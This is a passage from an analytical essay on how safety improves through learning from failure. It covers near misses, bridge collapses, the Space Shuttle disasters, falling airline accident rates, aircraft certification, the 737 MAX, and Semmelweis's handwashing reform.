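Surgeons still improved on balance, because they had about 32 successes for every death, and the small benefits of those successes together outweighed the harm associated with one death. The researchers explain the results by arguing that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, but blame other people's failures on mistakes, which they then try to avoid. The bias that creates false learning from failure can't easily explain these results, since it would make a surgeon's own failures look helpful. A surgeon might instead have started taking on sicker patients in ways the records didn't capture. The researchers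 found no significant link between a surgeon's past failures and the measured risk of later patients, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures?*, found that heart surgeons learn from their own failures up to a point and then stop. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that a surgeon's own failures don't help at all. Together, the studies leave the average effect of failure on later performance uncertain, but they don't cast doubt on particular cases in which investigators traced a fault and removed it. It seems likely that organisations can learn a great deal from failure but that many don't.

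### Near misses that look like successes

People often take near misses as proof that all is well, when they could learn from them without suffering a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't.

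Feeling safer after a near miss can be rational, because a hazard that does no harm several times may be less dangerous than people feared. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this does not fully explain the feeling. People felt less at risk even when they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

How people describe a near miss to themselves also matters. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, counted only good outcomes that depended on chance as near misses, and used situations such as a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. They report that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Woodier's review of near-miss reporting draws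 on related work that contrasts "got away with it" with "something almost happened". A homeowner whose roof survives a hurricane because the wind changed direction could truthfully use either description.

Airlines show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that US airlines between 1990 and 2007 improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Madsen explains in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* that airlines learned from near misses in categories already known to have caused accidents. If so, near misses mostly reinforced lessons already learned from crashes, and did much less to reveal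 new hazards.

Near-miss counts also need a denominator. A Georgetown University article gives one month of data from airports where equipment recorded how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 such cases and Minneapolis–St Paul had 6, and the article says that near collisions were 31 per cent more frequent at Atlanta. But Atlanta had 253,360 encounters between aircraft and Minneapolis–St Paul had 64,607, so on these figures Atlanta's rate was slightly lower, at 8.3 near collisions per 100,000 encounters compared with 9.3. None of these cases ended in a collision, and a manager can't tell from the counts alone whether the controllers were skilful or lucky.

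The tendency to dismiss near misses can change. Design World reports on a study of faults during uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010, which found that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation within one agency, but it suggests that managers can influence whether an organisation learns from a near miss.

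### Bridge collapses thirty years apart

Long periods of success can also lead designers to go beyond what past failures have taught them. Sibly and Walker (1977), in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, studied major bridge failures and noticed that they came about thirty years apart, each in a different type of bridge. The engineer Henry Petroski developed this idea in *Design Paradigms* (1994).

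| Year | Bridge | Type | What the design did not adequately allow for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Trussed cast-iron girder | Twisting of the girder, or perhaps metal fatigue |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Iron truss on tall piers | Wind pressure |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | The bridge's own weight and buckling |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Oscillation in wind |
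| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin plates |

In their account, the first engineers to use a new type of bridge know that they don't fully understand it, so they allow large safety margins. The bridges stand up, and later engineers make them longer, lighter and cheaper. Eventually some effect that was too weak to matter in the early bridges becomes strong enough to destroy one. One generation of designers replaces another in roughly thirty years, so those who stretch the design furthest may never have worked with the people who worried about it at the start.

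The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits this account well. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and builders responded with heavy, stiff decks. In the twentieth century a new theory showed, correctly, that the weight of a long bridge and its cables helps to hold the deck steady under traffic and steady wind. Designers used it to justify ever thinner decks. The Golden Gate Bridge, opened in 1937, had a stiffening truss 1/168 as deep as its main span was long. The ratio was 1/209 for the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge of 1939 and 1/350 for Tacoma Narrows. The theory did not cover how a light, flexible deck can draw energy from the wind and twist further with each swing. Four months after Tacoma Narrows opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour tore it apart.

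There had also been near misses. The Bronx–Whitestone deck moved noticeably in the wind, and the Tacoma Narrows deck had rippled since before the bridge opened. Tacoma Narrows was the same type of bridge as its successful predecessors, but it differed in the one proportion that mattered. Design stability therefore has to mean similarity in whatever determines the danger, and engineers may not know what that is until something fails.

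The evidence for a regular cycle is much weaker than the evidence for this mechanism. The gaps between the dates, 32, 28, 33 and 30 years, look impressively regular at first. Suppose the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random in the 123 years between them. Four gaps of 28 years take up 112 of those years and leave 11, so the probability that no gap is shorter than 28 years is (11/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400.

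But this calculation assumes that the choice of collapses had nothing to do with their dates, and there were many other collapses to choose from. Wind destroyed the deck of the Wheeling suspension bridge in 1854. A railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed in 1876, killing about 90 people. Part of the rebuilt Quebec Bridge fell in 1916, and the collapse of the Silver Bridge on the Ohio River killed 46 people in 1967. If notable collapses happen at random every five years on average, there is a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one between 28 and 33 years after any given collapse. Someone free to choose could find four such gaps in a row about 24 per cent of the time. Sibly and Walker had less freedom, because they wanted failures that revealed something new about a type of bridge. Still, deciding which failures qualify takes judgement, and a few different decisions would break the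 pattern.

Petroski's forecast is a fairer test of the thirty-year timetable. He suggested that the next major failure might come around 2000 and that cable-stayed bridges were a likely candidate. London's Millennium Bridge closed in June 2000, two days after opening, because it swayed under pedestrians, but it was a suspension footbridge, and engineers fixed the problem with dampers. The Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007 and killed 13 people, but it was a 1960s truss bridge with undersized connecting plates. Neither clearly fits the forecast. It seems reasonable to accept that success can lead designers into danger, but to ignore the timetable.

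### The Space Shuttle and the normalisation of deviance

The safety margins of NASA's Space Shuttle eroded within a single generation of engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance. People notice a departure from the design, investigate it, decide it is tolerable, and then treat it as normal the next time. Each decision looks reasonable because it departs only slightly from the one before.

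The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage these rings. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Tests suggested that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind the first, so the engineers accepted the damage and NASA kept flying. As damage became more common in 1984 and 1985, engineers went from asking why the rings were eroding to asking whether the erosion was within the range they had already accepted.

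The warnings became stronger. In January 1985, after unusually cold weather, gas got past a first ring and left soot behind it. After a flight that April, engineers found that gas had burned through the first ring in another kind of joint and damaged the second. NASA placed a formal constraint on launches in response, but waived it before every later flight. The evening before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died the next day.

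The engineers had useful data but did not present it in a way that showed the pattern. They concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. Including the undamaged flights would have helped. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. The rings in the joints between segments were damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures below 18°C (65°F), but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250 (35 in 8,855). This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line at 18°C comes from looking at the data. However, the forecast for the launch was around freezing, far colder than any earlier flight.

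The seven safe returns with damaged rings were also weak evidence of safety. If each such flight had carried a 35 per cent chance of disaster, all seven would still have returned about 5 per cent of the time.

Vaughan argued that engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the rules allowed them to redefine what was acceptable. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. Her account explains well why people kept approving flights that look reckless in hindsight. It fits the final months less well, because some Thiokol engineers had not come to see the damage as normal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a July 1985 memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe. Historians also naturally study the two defects that destroyed shuttles, rather than the many others that engineers knew about and accepted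 without losing one. Without knowing how often accepting a defect turned out to be right, we can't say how strong a warning sign acceptance was.

Normalisation of deviance can happen without a large bureaucracy or a new technology. Georgetown University gives the example of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, whose pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000. That kind of approach had worked before, but this time the aircraft ran off the runway, broke through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

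After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster joint, and the shuttle flew 87 successful missions before the next disaster. But NASA had not changed its habit of accepting unexplained damage, and it also accepted damage from the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design required that no debris from the tank hit the shuttle, but foam had been coming off since the first flight, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the boosters, and managers allowed the next missions to go ahead.

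*Columbia* launched in January 2003, and a piece of foam hit its left wing 82 seconds later. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model based on tests with debris hundreds of times smaller. Engineers also asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, and again all seven astronauts died. Investigators later fired a piece of foam of about the same size at a wing panel, and it made a hole roughly 40 centimetres across.

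## Commercial aviation: fifty years of falling accident rates

NASA's shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. Airlines now make that many flights every two minutes, and fewer than one flight in five million has a fatal accident. Few dangerous technologies have improved for so long or been documented so well, so commercial aviation is a good case for testing whether a steady fall in accidents comes from many small corrections.

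### How steady was the fall?

Barnett and Reig Torra estimated a passenger's risk of dying in each of six periods, and MIT lists their estimates. The halving times in this table are calculated as if the risk fell steadily from the middle of one period to the middle of the next.

| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times | 9.1 years |
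| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times | 12.6 years |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times | 9.5 years |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times | 6.5 years |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times | 9.4 years |

Over the whole series, the risk fell by a factor of 39, or 5.3 halvings. The midpoints of the first and last periods are 47.5 years apart, so on average the risk halved about every nine years, falling by about 7 per cent a year.

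The pace was slightly uneven. The largest improvement came between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017. On the trend of the previous three decades, which had a halving time of about ten years, that improvement would have taken nearly 16 years. It took ten, so the discontinuity is about six years, well short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. Ten-year averages can blur a jump partway through a period, but including the final period only raises the discontinuity to a little over six years.

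Deaths also fell, even though traffic was growing. According to Cirium, an aviation data company, crashes used to kill about 1,000 passengers a year. The annual average was 680 in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and about 137 in 2020–2024, although the pandemic reduced flying in that last period.

The world average combines very different risks. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–2022 there was about one death per 80 million boardings in the group that includes the United States, the European Union and China, and the risk was about the same in the group that includes Brazil, India and Turkey. In the rest of the world it was 36.5 times as high, or about one in 2.2 million, which was roughly the world average in 2000. These figures imply that the most dangerous group had about 14 per cent of the boardings and 85 per cent of the deaths. The world average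 can therefore fall just because people in safer countries fly more. But the risk in the most dangerous group also roughly halved in the final period, so this can't explain the whole decline.

Some countries may improve more slowly because they investigate less. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that governments had completed only 63 per cent of the accident reports that international rules required for 2019–2023. In Africa, which had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025, they had completed 19 per cent. Unfinished investigations can explain only part of the difference between regions, because the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, completed 81 per cent, more than any other region, and still had about twice the world's accident rate.

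### Has progress stalled since 2019?

Counts of fatal airline accidents in 2025 range from three to eight, depending on the source. IATA counts eight. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* counts four, because it covers only scheduled flights. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts three. It covers only Western-built jets for more than 40 passengers, and it leaves out the year's worst crash because investigators had not yet classified its cause. In that crash, an Air India Boeing 787 lost engine thrust just after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. No airline crash in the first nine months of 2026 came close to that toll, but there were several smaller ones. In March, for example, a regional jet hit a fire truck while landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York,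 killing both pilots.

Accident rates fluctuate from year to year, so five-year averages show the trend better than any single year. ICAO's accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO 2025), then fell to 2.2 in 2025. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives five-year averages for fatality risk, which counts a crash that kills everyone on board as one and a crash that kills half of them as a half. The average fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2012–2016 to 0.12 in 2015–2019, and it was still 0.12 in 2021–2025.

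If the risk had kept halving every nine years, it would be about 0.08 by now. But a risk of 0.12 corresponds to only about 21 total losses in five years, and chance alone can easily shift a count that small by a fifth. The earlier average is about as uncertain. Airlines may have stopped getting safer around 2019, but there are too few losses to tell.

### Warning pilots about the ground

One of the deadliest kinds of crash happens when pilots fly a working aircraft into a mountain, the ground or the sea without realising how close it is. In the late 1960s Don Bateman, an engineer at a company that later became part of Honeywell, developed a system to warn them. It uses a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. If that height shrinks too fast, the system sounds an alarm so that the pilots can pull up.

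Some airlines bought the system voluntarily, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not require it until after a crash. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Washington's Dulles airport, thought their approach clearance allowed them to descend immediately. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Within weeks, the FAA ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems by the end of 1975.

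The early system sensed only the ground directly below the aircraft, so it gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when its alarm sounded. The pilots had about 12 seconds, which was not enough to clear the ridge, and 159 people died. By then Bateman's team was working on a version that compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and can warn of a mountain up to about a minute ahead. It entered service in 1996, and the FAA made such systems compulsory in stages between 2002 and 2005. Getting from the original invention to a good warning on nearly every airliner took more than thirty years.

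Airbus reports that the rate of fatal crashes into terrain was 87 per cent lower for the generation of jets that began in 1980 than for the one before. It credits terrain warning, cockpit screens and better navigation displays. But the older jets also had Bateman's first system from the mid-1970s, and they made more of their flights when training and airports were worse. The drop therefore probably reflects several changes rather than one device. Warnings also help only if pilots respond. In 2010 an Airblue Airbus A321 flew into hills near Islamabad after repeated terrain warnings, and 152 people died.

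### Confidential reports and crew training

About six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting such events, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes the names, and the FAA normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. ASRS has received about two million reports, and its staff issue alerts about hazards they find in them.

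It is hard to know how many crashes ASRS has prevented. We can't calculate an accident rate from its reports either, because people choose whether to file them. If reports of runway confusion doubled, confusion might have doubled, or pilots might have come to trust the system more.

Crew training changed after another crash. In December 1978 the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while his crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned the fuel, but neither he nor the first officer made the captain grasp how little was left. The DC-8 ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, recommended that airlines train captains to listen to their crews and other crew members to speak up. NASA held a workshop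 on the subject in 1979, and United introduced a course in 1981. This training, now called crew resource management, became standard over the following two decades.

The best-known success of crew resource management is United Flight 232. In 1989 an engine on this DC-10 burst and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots without normal controls. The crew and an off-duty instructor steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The captain gave much of the credit to crew training, but this is only one case, and the crew was lucky to have an instructor on board. In 2001 Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training and found that participants generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour. They could not establish whether it reduced accidents, which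 were already so rare that comparing trained and untrained crews would have required an enormous number of flights.

### The 83 per cent claim

In the late 1990s the FAA set a goal of cutting the US fatality rate by 80 per cent by 2007. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions, formed to pursue it. CAST later reported that fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008.

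CAST chose its safety measures by reviewing past accidents and estimating how likely each proposed measure would have been to prevent them. Suppose a type of crash accounts for 20 per cent of the risk, a device would prevent half of those crashes, and 80 per cent of the fleet will carry it. The device should remove 8 per cent of the total risk (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8). The team added up these estimates, counting each prevented crash only once, so it could compare packages of measures before airlines paid for them.

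The FAA attributes the 83 per cent fall in measured risk to CAST's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so the figure is not an estimate of what CAST's measures achieved on their own.

The fall was unusually fast. For US airlines, the risk per boarding fell from one in 2.2 million in 1994–1996 to one in 127.2 million in 2007–2015, a drop of 98 per cent, according to Barnett's figures in slides from NEXTOR (2019), a university research consortium. If the risk had halved every nine years, it would have fallen by about 70 per cent.

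The comparison makes the airlines' record look better than it was in two ways. The FAA chose its baseline just after some very bad years, and in 1996 alone TWA Flight 800 and ValuJet Flight 592 killed 340 people. The slides also skip 1997–2006, which included the attacks of September 2001 and a crash in New York two months later that killed 265. The later figure depends almost entirely on the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, which killed 50 people. *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024) still described it as the country's last major airline disaster. With only somewhat worse luck, the period could have had five such crashes, but even then the risk per boarding would have been about 90 per cent lower than in the mid-1990s. This drop in risk is the strongest sign of a sudden improvement in the airline record, and it came from dozens of measures at once.

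### How separate steps make a smooth curve

The total accident rate can fall smoothly even if accidents from individual causes fall suddenly. In an invented example, five causes account for 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of the original risk. Every ten years, a new remedy immediately prevents 90 per cent of the accidents from one cause, starting with the largest.

| Year | Share of original risk from the cause remedied | Total risk afterwards | Fall in total |
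|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | |
| 10 | 40% | 64 | 36% |
| 20 | 25% | 41.5 | 35% |
| 30 | 15% | 28 | 33% |
| 40 | 12% | 17.2 | 39% |
| 50 | 8% | 10 | 42% |

Each remedy is a sudden breakthrough against one cause of accidents, but the total falls by 33 to 42 per cent each decade. Measured against a halving time of nine years, even the step in year 10 would be a discontinuity of only about six years of progress.

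Slow adoption makes the fall in accident rates even more gradual. The current generation of jets began in 1988 with the Airbus A320, whose computers can stop a pilot from pushing the aircraft beyond safe limits. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control is 91 per cent lower for this generation than for the previous one. Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its own aircraft made 79 per cent of this generation's flights in 2025, but the difference is so large that the technology probably had some effect. Yet 37 years after the A320 entered service, the new generation made only 59 per cent of all jet flights.

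The smooth decline in accident rates could therefore have come from many small improvements or from a series of large ones, each aimed at one cause of accidents. The histories of terrain warning and flight control suggest that some improvements were large. But none of them could have produced the whole decline alone, and the rate would have leveled off if engineers had stopped finding new causes to address.

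### Why testing can't show that an airliner is safe enough

Regulators require any catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be "extremely improbable", which they usually take to mean less than about one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). When they set this limit, they calculated it roughly from the accident rate. There was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about one in ten of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might fail catastrophically in about 100 different ways, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

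Testing can't show that a system meets this target. If a system fails with probability *p* in each hour, the probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This is about 5 per cent when *np* is 3. So if a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

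To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to fly that long. The world's airlines made 35.2 million flights in 2025. At that rate, they would need about 34 years if an average jet flight lasts two and a half hours. A single failure during the three billion hours would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion.

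*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similarly bleak conclusion. If the only evidence about a program is that it has run for some length of time without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours of successful testing therefore gives little support to a claim about the next billion hours.

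### Downer's argument and the engineers' replies

The sociologist John Downer builds on this problem in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He accepts that modern airliners are extraordinarily reliable, but argues that tests and calculations could not have established this before the aircraft entered service. Engineers have to judge whether test conditions resemble real use in every way that matters. In 1988, for example, part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. The aircraft had made about 90,000 flights. Boeing had pressurised a test fuselage 150,000 times, but that fuselage was new, while the one that failed had spent years in salty air as the bonding in its joints deteriorated.

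Downer argues that manufacturers achieve such reliability mainly by changing their designs slowly. Airlines fly similar aircraft for millions of hours, investigators examine the failures, and engineers apply the lessons to the next model. The reliability of earlier airliners is therefore a fairly good guide to that of a new one. This is design stability in the sense used earlier. If he is right, a radically new machine would be less safe even if the same engineers tested it just as carefully. Concorde offers some support, with one fatal crash in fewer than 100,000 flights, a rate of more than ten per million. But one crash is very little evidence, and the rate had been zero until it happened in July 2000, after 24 years of passenger service.

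Certification engineers combine independent parts, so they don't have to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by testing a complete system. If each of two computers fails less than three times in 100,000 hours, and either can fly the aircraft alone, the chance that both fail in the same hour is less than about 10⁻⁹ (3 × 10⁻⁵ squared). By the rule of three, 100,000 hours of testing for each computer would be enough, which is practical. The rules are also meant to exclude any single failure that would be catastrophic, however unlikely it seems. For software, engineers normally require more thorough design, review and testing the more dangerous a fault would be, instead of calculating a failure rate.

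This reply is weak because it assumes that the two computers fail independently. If 1 per cent of one computer's failures also disable the other, both will fail about three times in ten million hours, or 300 times the target. United Flight 232 had three hydraulic systems, and engineers had considered the loss of all three practically impossible. But the lines ran close together in the tail, and fragments of the engine cut them all. Engineers learn little about whether one event could disable two parts by testing each part separately, so they still need experience and imagination.

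John Rushby, a computer scientist who has studied aircraft certification, offers another reply in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011). He argues that careful development can give good reason to think that a program has no dangerous faults, in which case it will never fail however long it runs. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure of this, and that a faulty program would fail about once in 10,000 hours. After 50,000 hours without a failure, they could be over 99.9 per cent sure. A modest amount of experience can therefore be strong evidence when combined with good evidence from elsewhere. But such experience does little to rule out faults that very rarely cause failures. If a faulty program would fail only once in ten million hours, the same 50,000 hours would leave the engineers about 90 per cent sure, as before.

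The record of new aircraft also suggests that Downer's account puts too much weight on slow change. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, and no passenger died in a crash of one until 2013. The 787, which has a largely composite body and a new electrical system, entered service in 2011 and had no fatal crash until 2025. Its batteries overheated in early 2013, one catching fire, and regulators grounded the fleet for several months, but nobody died. Downer could answer that both aircraft kept the familiar shape and drew on much of what engineers had learned from earlier jets. That is plausible, but it makes his claim harder to test, because almost any successful airliner will resemble its predecessors in some respects. It seems safest to conclude that confidence in very low failure rates requires service experience, but that good engineering can make a new design fairly safe before that experience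 exists.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX differed from earlier 737s more than it appeared to. It was an updated version of an aircraft that had entered service in 1968, and Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly it with little extra training. But its engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilot.

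MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which air met the wing. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, the software would repeatedly push the nose down. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would quickly recognise this and counter it. In October 2018 the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 failed to do so, and 189 people died when the plane crashed off Indonesia. In March 2019 the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died.

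The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same malfunction on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. Their written report left out much of what happened, and mechanics returned the aircraft to service.

The industry learned from the first MAX crash, but too slowly to prevent the second. Investigators soon suspected the sensor and MCAS, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had told pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and it let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came 132 days after the first. Regulators then grounded the MAX for about 20 months. The revised software compares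 two sensors and can't repeatedly push the nose down.

The case supports Downer's argument that a long safety record is evidence about a new design only to the extent that the new design resembles the old ones. A few lines of software made the new design different in a way that mattered, as the thinner deck did at Tacoma Narrows. Certification engineers can fairly object that the normal methods, properly applied, would have found this fault, since it did not take billions of flight hours to see that a single sensor could fail. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. The crashes are therefore better evidence that people can fail to use the available methods than that those methods are inadequate.

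### Can a system become too safe to learn?

In *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001), the French safety researcher René Amalberti argued that learning from failure becomes less effective as accidents become rarer. In systems with fewer than about one disaster per million uses, he wrote, accidents usually result from combinations of small problems, none of which could cause even a serious incident alone. An investigator may fully explain one such combination without making the next one less likely. For the same reason, incident reports become much less useful for predicting disasters. He also warned that adding rules and safeguards can make a system harder to operate without making it safer.

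Amalberti suggested that the disaster rate levels off at about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per use, or one in two million. Airlines have since become safer than that. IATA reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. If there is a floor, it is lower than he thought. The 737 MAX crashes also don't fit his description of accidents well. Investigators found many contributing factors, but a faulty sensor connected to powerful software was clearly a serious hazard.

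The collision near Washington in January 2025 is an even better test of his claim about incident reports. A regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The helicopter's route passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude near the river's eastern bank could be only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

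The danger was visible in data from a voluntary reporting system that, in the words of NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy, the "FAA could have used any time". FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB found 15,214 "close-proximity events" near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, in which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the two were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that the initial estimates conflicted with later ones, so the larger total is uncertain, but there is no doubt that aircraft often came close.

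The NTSB's final finding of probable cause, quoted in FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, puts most of the responsibility on the FAA. The FAA had placed the helicopter route too close to the approach path, had not regularly reviewed it, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. Air traffic control also relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding one another, which is difficult at night over a brightly lit city. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the FAA had received repeated warnings. In this case the danger was evident from incident reports, contrary to what Amalberti would lead us to expect. The FAA had the data and could have restricted helicopter traffic near the airport, as it did within weeks of the crash.

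The years without a collision probably made the route look safer than it was. By the rule of three, the 39 months covered by the data could have passed without a collision even if the true rate was nearly one a year. Thirty years without one would still have been compatible with a rate of one a decade. The close calls were much better evidence of the risk, because there were thousands of them and in each one the only remaining protection was a pilot looking out of the window.

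## Medicine: anaesthesia, infection and hospital safety

No single remedy explains the long fall in airline deaths, but handwashing in medicine is a better candidate for a breakthrough. In 1847, deaths in one Vienna maternity clinic fell by about four-fifths within two months of doctors starting to wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

### Handwashing in Vienna

The General Hospital of Vienna had two maternity clinics, and which one a woman entered depended largely on the day of the week. Medical students and junior doctors trained in Clinic 1, and midwives trained in Clinic 2. Many women died of puerperal fever, an infection that follows childbirth, and far more died in Clinic 1 than in Clinic 2. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in Clinic 1, suspected that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from autopsies, which the student midwives did not attend. In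 mid-May 1847 he made everyone in the clinic wash with chlorine.

Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the clinic's death rates from his records:

| Period in Clinic 1 | Women admitted | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840–October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846–March 1847 | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
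| April 1847 | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | 294 | 36 | 12.2% |
| June 1847–February 1849 | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

Chlorine washing cannot explain the first fall in deaths, in November 1846, because nobody was doing it yet. Semmelweis later explained that another assistant, Breit, had taken over his post for those months, and that Breit and his students rarely went to autopsies. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis, who did autopsies regularly, came back. His explanation is a good one, even though he thought of it afterwards. Deaths in Clinic 1 usually peaked around December, so one would have expected a seasonal rise that winter.

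In 1848, the only full calendar year of handwashing under Semmelweis, Clinic 1 and the other clinic had the same death rate, 1.3 per cent, so the gap between them had closed. The earlier death rates for Clinic 1 are also too low, because in bad months the staff moved sick women to other wards, where their deaths did not count against the clinic. This practice stopped after the handwashing began, so the true improvement was probably larger than the table shows.

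This was a discontinuity. In 1846 the death rate in Clinic 1 was 11.4 per cent, no better than its average since 1840, so there was no earlier decline that could eventually have produced the same result. But the remedy mostly removed a danger that medicine had created. In the hospital's first 39 years the typical annual death rate was 0.8 per cent, and it rose after the hospital took up pathological anatomy in 1823.

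### Why the remedy spread slowly

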